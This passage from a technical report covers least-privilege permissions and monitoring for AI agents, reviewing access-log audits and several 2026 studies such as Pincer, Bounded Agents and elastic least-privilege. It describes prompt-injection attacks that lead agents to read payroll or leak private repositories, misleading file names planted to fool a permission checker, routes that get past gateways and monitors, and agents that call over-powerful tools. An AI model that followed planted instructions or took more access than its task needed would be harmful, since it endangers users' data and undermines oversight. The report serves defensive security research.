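A policy based on an access log has to generalise beyond the accesses recorded there. If it allowed only the invoices that the support agent has already read, it would block most of tomorrow's work. Allowing access to the whole finance database would block nothing but would also expose payroll.

An operator can choose between these extremes by testing each draft policy on later activity. Suppose the operator writes three policies from the first 60 days of a log, then replays the next 30 days against each. In those 30 days, the agent read 2,000 invoices, all for legitimate reasons.

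| Draft policy | Legitimate reads it would refuse | Surplus data it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Only the invoices in the first 60 days | 1,900 | None |
| All of this year's invoices | 12 | The rest of this year's invoices |
| The whole finance database | 0 | Older invoices, payroll and tax records |

The second policy is the best starting point. If the 12 refused reads all concern orders from last December, the operator could allow invoices from the past 12 months instead. The replay misses needs that didn't arise in those 30 days, and it counts a harmful read as legitimate unless someone has already identified it.

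Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule for updating the policy for agents that can temporarily borrow extra permissions. If an agent has borrowed the same permission in at least θ of its last n tasks, an audit flags that permission to be made permanent. With θ = 6 and n = 20, borrowing it in six of the last 20 tasks would be enough. The audit also flags for removal any permanent permission that the agent hasn't used during a review period. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use is evidence of a need but doesn't show that permanent access is safe. The proposal is conceptual and untested, so the best values of θ and n are unknown.

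### A coding agent's GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues also give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that its user can reach. The agent needs two tools, both read-only, to summarise one repository's open issues.

Suppose the log shows that the agent used 9 of the 40 tools in the past 90 days. Seven of them read data, one pushes code changes, and one opens pull requests, which ask a colleague to accept a change. That leaves 31 unused tools, of which 17 read and 14 write. After asking the owner, the reviewer might decide as follows:

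| Unused tools | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading build logs and security warnings | 7 | Keep, because the agent needs them when a build fails |
| Reading features that the team doesn't use | 10 | Remove |
| Commenting on issues and editing labels | 5 | Remove, because the owner can't name a task that needs them |
| Accepting changes and publishing releases | 4 | Remove, and leave these decisions to a person |
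| Deleting files, creating repositories and changing settings | 5 | Remove |

The agent keeps 16 tools, but its token hasn't changed. If the agent can run commands, it could use the old token to contact GitHub directly and do what the removed tools did. The reviewer therefore has to replace the token with a fine-grained one, which GitHub can limit to particular repositories and types of access.

Limiting repositories reduces access more than limiting tools here. Suppose the user can reach 50 repositories and the log shows the agent working in three. The old token allows 2,000 combinations of tool and repository (40 tools × 50 repositories), and the new arrangement allows 48 (16 × 3). Limiting the repositories alone reduces the total about 17-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for limiting the tools alone.

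Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. They argue that a token with read access to only one repository would have prevented this.

Some surplus access would remain after the reviewer removed the deletion tool, because the token permission that lets the agent push code also lets it delete files. The team could reduce the damage by requiring a person to approve any change to the main version of the code.

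### Unused permissions that the agent needs

The reviewer kept seven unused tools because 90 days without use is weak evidence that an agent doesn't need a permission. As with a baseline window, if a need arises at random λ times a year on average, the chance that a window of w years contains no sign of it is

e^(−λw)

A 90-day window is about 0.25 years long. The table gives the chance that a permission the agent needs will look unused:

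| How often the need arises | 90-day window | 180-day window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times a year | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 times a year | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Once a year | 78% | 61% | 37% |

If six tools are each needed about once a year, a 90-day log will probably show no use of four or five of them. A reviewer would need about three years of logs to have only a 5% chance of missing a given tool's use. Few agents will keep the same model and tools for that long.

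The logs of similar agents can partly replace a long history. If 20 coding agents run from the same template and each needs a permission once a year, the group needs it 20 times a year. The chance that none of them uses it in 90 days is then 0.7%. This assumes that the agents do similar work and need the permission at independent times.

The right decision also depends on how much harm a mistaken removal would do. If the owner can restore a permission within an hour, removing one that the agent needs once a year causes about an hour's delay a year. That delay is worth accepting to remove the agent's ability to delete repositories, but it may be too long if the agent needs to read build logs in the middle of the night while the shop's website is down.

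The formula doesn't apply to jobs that run on a fixed schedule. A job that runs every 90 days will always appear in a 90-day log, while a need that arises at random, once every 90 days on average, has a 37% chance of being absent. An annual tax export will be missing from most 90-day logs, but the reviewer can get its date from the owner, remove the permission now and schedule its return for the week of the export.

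Emergency permissions need separate treatment because they can be valuable even if an agent rarely uses them. Permission to undo a faulty software release, for example, might go unused for two years and then save a day's sales. The operator can keep it out of the agent's everyday token and let a named person activate it for an hour at a time. A rehearsal twice a year would confirm that this works. Activation should end automatically, since Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice.

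### Used permissions that the agent doesn't need

Recorded use can also overstate what an agent needs, because agents sometimes use more tools than a task requires. *OverAct* (2026) measures this with a scope inflation ratio:

ratio = number of tools the agent called / number of tools the task required

Suppose the coding agent needs two tools to summarise a repository's issues but uses four more to open the code, the build logs, the pull requests and the list of contributors. It has called six tools when it needed only two, so the ratio is 3. All six now have a recent date of last use, so a reviewer who checks only dates would keep them all.

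An agent can have a ratio of 1 and still have chosen badly, since it could have skipped a necessary tool and called an unnecessary one. *OverAct* therefore also measures the share of required tools that the agent called. To apply both measures, a reviewer could take a sample of 20 or 30 tasks and ask someone who knows the work to list the tools that each task required.

This kind of excess may be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

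Past misuse is a more dangerous reason that an unneeded permission can look necessary. If a planted instruction makes the support agent read payroll in March, reviewers in April will see that the agent used its payroll permission last month. Similarly, the thieves who stole Drift's tokens exported Cloudflare's support cases under Drift's credential. Reviewers that autumn could have classed bulk export as a permission in use and kept it.

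As with baselines, a reviewer can leave out flagged accesses until someone has investigated them. The reviewer can also require use in several separate tasks and ask the owner to explain any permission with only one or two recorded uses. These checks won't reveal misuse that is both frequent and unnoticed. For that, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the log, such as the owner's description of the agent's work.

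Even a perfect review leaves permissions available when the agent isn't using them. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps by counting the permissions that were available but unnecessary at each step. With broad access, these counts added up to an average of 117 per workflow. A perfect review would remove about 91 of these, which came from permissions the workflow never needed. The rest came from permissions needed at other steps, so they would remain.

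The other 26 came from permissions that the workflow did need, but at a different step. Half of that exposure occurred before the permission's first use and half after its last. Yu and colleagues chose both the workflows and the surplus permissions, so the proportions in real systems could be very different. Reducing the exposure from permissions needed at other steps requires systems that set permissions for each task or step.

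### How alerts and reviews help each other

An alert can help a reviewer find permissions an agent doesn't need. When an analyst investigates the support agent's first payroll read, they should ask first whether the read was harmful, and then why the agent could read payroll at all. If no task requires that access, the operator can remove the permission even if the read was an innocent mistake.

Removing the permission makes later monitoring easier. The next attempt to read payroll will fail, and a refused request is a clearer warning than a successful read that looks unusual.

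Removing permissions also reduces the number of possible first-time accesses. If the coding agent has used its nine tools in all three of its repositories, 27 combinations are familiar. Under the old token, another 1,973 could cause a first-time alert or hide an attack. After the review, only 21 unfamiliar combinations remain, few enough for the owner to decide in advance which should raise an alert.

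The review can also give the monitor useful information. If the owner expects a tax export in January, the monitor can treat that access as normal in January but suspicious in June. The monitor could use a lower alert threshold for permissions that the owner kept without a clear reason.

However, the monitor and the reviewer can make the same mistake because they rely on the same log. For example, both would accept the support agent's daily reads of full customer profiles, so their agreement is weak evidence that the agent needs the access.

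### Does behaviour improve risk scores?

Large companies have too many permissions to review at once, so they need to decide which to examine first. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, October 2026) tested whether records of behaviour improve that ranking. The test used 534 events from one AWS research account, such as someone attaching an administrator's role or widening access to stored files. Each event had a reference score for how urgently an analyst should review it, and these scores averaged about 20.

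Elsharkawy trained three models to predict this score. The first used only the policy and the access it granted. The second added facts about the surrounding systems, such as whether they held secrets. The third added behaviour recorded in the log, including failed requests, unfamiliar client software and logins without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity).

| | Policy only | With surrounding systems | With behaviour too |
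|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the score | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| High-priority events in the top 10 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| High-priority events in the top 25 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| High-priority events in the top 50 | 23 | 30 | 28 |

There were 30 high-priority events. Including behaviour improved the top of the list, which matters most to an analyst with little time, but an analyst who could review 50 events would have done slightly better without it.

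Elsharkawy also compared 207 pairs of events with the same policy and surroundings, in which one event followed normal behaviour and the other suspicious behaviour. The policy-only model necessarily gave both events the same score. The full model gave the suspicious event a higher score in 200 pairs, or 97%.

These results are weaker than they look, because an algorithm produced the reference scores partly from unfamiliar logins and the timing of activity. A model with access to behaviour was therefore almost certain to predict the scores better than one without it. The test shows that the model can learn such a scoring rule, but not that its rankings would match human analysts' judgement or prevent more attacks. Elsharkawy acknowledges that the scores don't come from human judgement and that one test account can't represent other organisations.

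The test also provides no evidence about first-time access. Elsharkawy planned to include whether an action was the principal's first of its kind, but the value was the same for every event, so the software dropped it.

Still, the test's distinction between urgency and dangerous permissions is useful for access reviews. The two events in each pair had equally dangerous permissions and differed only in urgency. A reviewer could use recent behaviour to decide which agents to examine first. The reviewer could then decide which permissions to remove based on the damage each could do, because even an agent that has behaved perfectly for a year may be able to delete every repository.

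### What the Five Eyes guidance advises

In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, also recommends continuous monitoring and regular security assessments in its summary of the guidance.

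One scenario in the guidance shows what can happen without later reviews. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

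The guidance also gives two simpler examples of excessive access: a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Logs alone might not reveal either problem. If the calendar agent serves the whole company, it may open every calendar within a month, so none of its access will look unused. The solution is to limit each request to the calendar of the person who made it.

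Permissions that start out narrow can also become excessive. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, then decides that the agent should also fix the problems it finds. The team adds broader write access than the fixes require and never revisits the decision. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews, and a new approval whenever an agent's work changes substantially. For the coding agent, that could mean a review as soon as it gets a new tool or starts work in a fourth repository, even if the next scheduled review is only a month away.

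## Experiments in narrowing agents' permissions

An access review produces one list of permissions for all of an agent's work. Several researchers have instead tried giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, as Microsoft's planned Dynamic Permissions would do.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives the best reason to narrow an agent's permissions, which is that the agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it or its attacker reasons. An attacker can get past a detector by finding one wording it doesn't recognise. Narrowing permissions also works without a baseline, examples of attacks or an analyst. If a support agent's token for a ticket covers only orders and invoices, a planted instruction to list salaries fails whether or not anyone notices it. Fitting permissions to each task was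 too much work for companies to do for employees, but an agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can read each one and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

### Predicting what a task needs

Noyan tested this idea on 600 task descriptions from an imaginary company, each labeled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and used it to predict the permissions for the other 100. Fixed limits for each department then removed any predicted permissions that its staff weren't allowed to use.

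Noyan weighted permissions by how dangerous they were and measured how much of the weighted total each method removed. The department limits alone removed 28%, and adding the predictions raised this to 84%, but 23% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that this figure must be below 10% for real use, and no version of the system met that threshold.

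The 84% also somewhat overstates the reduction, because it includes needed permissions that the system removed by mistake. Noyan ran no attacks, so the test measures how much a hijacked agent could reach, but not how much harm the system would prevent. About a third of the remaining excess came from a single permission to read the database. That permission would let the furniture shop's agent read payroll unless the operator divided it by table.

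### Attacks on agents with fewer permissions

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a system against attacks. The system works out a list of allowed tools from the user's request alone and blocks all others. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, it reduced the attacks' success rate by about 93%. But at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that wasn't on the list. The benefit may also be smaller for newer agents. The main test replayed runs of an older agent, against which 45.7% of the attacks had succeeded. A newer agent with no defence followed none of 20 planted instructions.

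In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) put a gate between the agent and the operating system. The gate checks each action and issues a single-use credential for exactly that action. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) assumed that an attacker already controls the model. In each of 609 combinations of task and attack, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. A gateway outside the model checked each call against the agent's permissions, the declared purpose of the task and the actions already taken in that session. The check on earlier actions is necessary because an agent may be allowed to read private files and to send email, but not to do one after the other.

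| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Four of them deleted a file after reading something, a combination that Muruaga hadn't prohibited. The other 14 used the same type of action as the task itself, such as creating a calendar event during a task that involved writing to the calendar. On another benchmark, 60% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the agent had permission for that action.

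### Pincer: permissions from past requests

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a coding agent's history to decide what the agent may access. Coding agents often run programs whose effects are hard to judge in advance, so the system controls access to files instead of commands. At first, the main agent, called the worker, can see file names but can't open any files. When it needs a file, it sends the path and the type of access to a second language model, called the digital twin, which grants or refuses the request. The operating system enforces the decision, so the worker can't get around it by opening the file from a script. Any access granted ends with the task.

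The twin records each of the user's requests and the files the agent used for it. One entry might pair a request to summarise tax documents with reads of "/taxes/w2.txt" and "/taxes/return2025.txt". When the user next asks about taxes, the twin can infer that files in that folder are probably relevant. Like a baseline, the record shows which accesses are usual, but it also gives some evidence of what a task needs because it links each access to a request.

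Rathee and colleagues trust the user's requests but not the access patterns, because an attacker can influence the file names in them. For example, an attacker could add a file called "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" to a shared code project that the user's computer then downloads. The next time the user asks about taxes, both the worker and the twin may mistake the file for a misplaced tax return. If the twin grants access, the record then contains a precedent for granting it again.

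Pincer therefore replaces each part of a path with a random-looking code before the twin decides:

| Real path | What the twin might see |
|---|---|
| /taxes/w2.txt | /a332/77a1 |
| /taxes/return2025.txt | /a332/0c9e |
| /projects/taxreturn2025-corrected.txt | /5be8/d410 |

The twin can still detect that the first two files share a folder and that the third is elsewhere, but the misleading name no longer affects its decision. The codes depend on a secret key because a language model might recognise the standard hash of a common file name.

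The codes hide names, but the record still shows past accesses. It includes every file the worker used, even those the user never approved, so an earlier attack could make a password file look like a normal part of tax work. The same could happen with any baseline.

The twin votes three times on each request, and all three votes must be in favour:

1. The first vote uses only the user's requests, the coded record and the coded path.
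2. The second also uses the file's contents, the worker's stated reason and its earlier requests in the session. This allows rules such as "no files that contain passwords".
3. The third adds to the first vote's information a list of expected files, which the twin writes when the task begins. This makes it harder for an attacker to widen the task gradually.

Pincer grants a request only if all three votes approve it. Rathee and colleagues prove that it therefore never grants a request that the first vote refuses, even if a malicious file sways the second. The proof doesn't show that the first vote is always right.

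Pincer was tested on invented histories of two users, a software developer and a lawyer, with 138 attacks and 161 harmless tasks. The table covers the cases where the worker requested the file in question.

| Who decides | Harmful requests granted (developer / lawyer) | Legitimate requests refused (developer / lawyer) |
|---|---|---|
| A model without the user's history | 49% / 31% | 2% / 6% |
| A model with unprotected history | 62% / 33% | 2% / 4% |
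| A policy fixed at the start of the task | 64% / 16% | 9% / 2% |
| Pincer | 28% / 8% | 10% / 9% |

The model with unprotected history granted more harmful requests than the one without history, which supports the decision not to trust access patterns. Pincer was the safest for both users but refused the most legitimate requests. The results for the developer and the lawyer aren't directly comparable, because the team used a different language model for each.

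Pincer also used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the other methods, which themselves used two to five times as many as an agent with no protection. It can't detect when the worker copies a secret from one permitted file into another, so Rathee and colleagues recommend using it together with checks on tool calls.

### Making powerful permissions cost more

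The elastic least-privilege proposal from Parkinson and colleagues puts a price on extra access. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others, within limits that its owner sets. Each loan ends automatically, and more powerful permissions have shorter loans: up to 60 minutes for reading, for example, but only 20 for writing. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ hw

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), and h rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s depends on how many of three things the session has: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 with one of these and 3 with two, and the system always refuses a request that would add the third.

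The agent draws on a budget that slowly refills, and it loses all its borrowed permissions if the budget runs out. Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted text, and has to fix a bug in a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission raises s to 3, so the total is 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes and then borrows write access for another six, the whole task uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

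In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect the user's private code. The agent can get temporary access to eight private projects, but a ninth would exceed its limit. It still can't publish the code, because that would complete the forbidden combination.

The same rule could prevent the support agent from doing its job. A customer's email is untrusted text and an invoice is sensitive data, so the agent couldn't send a reply after reading both. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the owner would need to grant exceptions for some legitimate work, but an exception for replies would remove this protection from the agent's most common task.

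They prove that the system blocks forbidden combinations and limits total borrowing, whatever the model does. The proof assumes that the agent has no other route to the data and that every resource is labeled correctly. The two examples come from a short simulation with illustrative numbers and no real agent. They also suggest that agents would choose weaker permissions if shown the prices, but didn't test this.

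### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

Agents don't always choose the weakest tool that would work. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), 6 of 11 models used over-powerful tools in more than 30% of cases. In each of the 544 scenarios, an agent has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, all of which can do the job. For instance, it could change an employee's manager through the normal HR form or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted the cases in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

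The 30% therefore includes cases in which models tried ordinary tools first, so it doesn't measure how often they preferred powerful tools from the start. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. Across models, rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and also tried instructing the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The agent could ignore both the labels and the instruction. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most in safe completion.

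| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the agent often tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool anyway. When it also had the instruction, it was more likely to retry the first tool, which then worked. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't help any of the models. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, finished only 45% of tasks with privilege labels, compared with 82% without them. The experiment tested only the information part of the elastic proposal, because it had no budget or enforcement.

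Training can also change how much authority an agent uses. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use only the authority its task needed. The rate of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

These results matter for monitoring because an ordinary fault can make an agent use unfamiliar tools. If the invoice service fails for ten minutes, a dozen support agents might try the general database tool for the first time. The monitor should check for recent errors before treating these calls as an attack.

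### Asking users to decide

Another way to narrow permissions is to let users write the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people with no software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

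One group approved every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote a policy in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Step-by-step approval | Automatic review | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
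| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Decisions during the day | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The policies did worst because participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. People in the other two groups approved the same kinds of action 40% and 46% of the time. Yan can't explain the difference, though people may have relaxed because they had already written rules. The gap between policies and step-by-step approval is fairly solid, but the gap between policies and automatic review could more easily be due to chance.

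"Automatic review" also relied heavily on people. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so people made every refusal in that group. Some of the overreach may have been welcome, since about 90% of the people who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call.

More specific permission choices may help. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that lets a user approve, for example, searches within one project folder instead of every use of the search tool. In 50 real sessions from six developers, it detected 278 of the 291 times an agent went beyond what the user had approved. In a separate study of 16 people, participants gave lasting permission in 46% of their decisions, compared with 13% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. However, Conleash usually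 asks the user what to do when an agent exceeds its permission, and Yan's participants often said yes.

### What the protection costs

Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge these systems by wrongful refusals, effort and delay as well as by the attacks they prevent. The trials used different attacks and tasks, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Trial | Harmful access | Legitimate work | User effort | Delay or computing cost |
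|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | Removed 84% of weighted permissions | 23% of tasks lacked a permission | Requests for missing permissions, or failed tasks | Probably well under a second |
| Muruaga | 18 of 609 attacks succeeded | 9 to 14 percentage points fewer tasks completed | Approval of high-impact actions | 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of checks |
| Rathee and colleagues | Granted 8% to 28% of harmful requests | Refused 9% to 10% of requests | Little, since the twin decides | Two to three times the tokens of other methods |
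| Li and colleagues | Flagged 96% of crossings in real sessions | Interrupted about 2% of harmless calls in a benchmark | Choosing the scope of each approval | About 4.7 seconds per call without stored results |
| Yan, written policies | Blocked 40% of overreach | Most required actions went ahead | Four rules and 11 decisions | 129 seconds of the user's time |

Muruaga's gateway has the best combination of protection and speed, but someone has to classify the tools and write rules forbidding certain combinations for each kind of work. In one test, leaving out one of these rules let 40% of attempted data thefts succeed.

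The wrongful refusals weaken the case for dropping monitoring. A system that predicts which permissions a task needs is a kind of detector and has the same base-rate problem. Suppose the shop's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day, and one contains an attack. If the system wrongly refuses something in 10% of tasks, it interrupts about 100 legitimate tasks for each attack it stops. Few operators would accept that from a blocking detector. They would probably loosen the permissions until the complaints stopped, restoring some of the surplus access.

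### What is left for a monitor

When no task needs a permission, as with the support agent's access to payroll, removing it is still better than monitoring its use.

Narrowing permissions fails when the task requires the access an attacker wants to misuse. To answer Dana, the agent has to read an invoice and write a message. A planted instruction could make it copy a bank account number into that message, or open 400 other invoices with the same permission. Attacks of this kind got past Muruaga's gateway most often. A baseline of tables wouldn't detect them either, so the monitor has to check details the permission doesn't cover, such as how many invoices the agent opens, whether each belongs to the order in the ticket, and who receives the message.

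If a review has permanently removed a permission, a refused request for it is a clear warning. But if software chooses new permissions for each task and makes 100 mistakes a day, most refusals are the software's errors. An analyst would have to rank the refusals, perhaps by how rarely similar agents use the resource.

A monitor can also check which permissions an agent is given. Noyan's classifier reads the task description, so an attacker who can alter that text can get the agent extra permissions before it starts. The agent's later accesses would all be within its permissions, but a monitor might detect that payroll access was granted for one refund ticket and not for thousands of others.

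Some attacks would be visible only across sessions. Muruaga's gateway discards its record of the agent's actions when a session ends, so an agent could read private data in one session and send it out in the next. To detect this, a monitor needs a log that covers both sessions and shows where the data in the second one came from. Pincer also depends on access records, because its twin uses them to determine which files a task normally needs. Noyan also sees permission systems and anomaly detection as complementary, and suggests running the permission system without blocking at first and sending its results to a detector.
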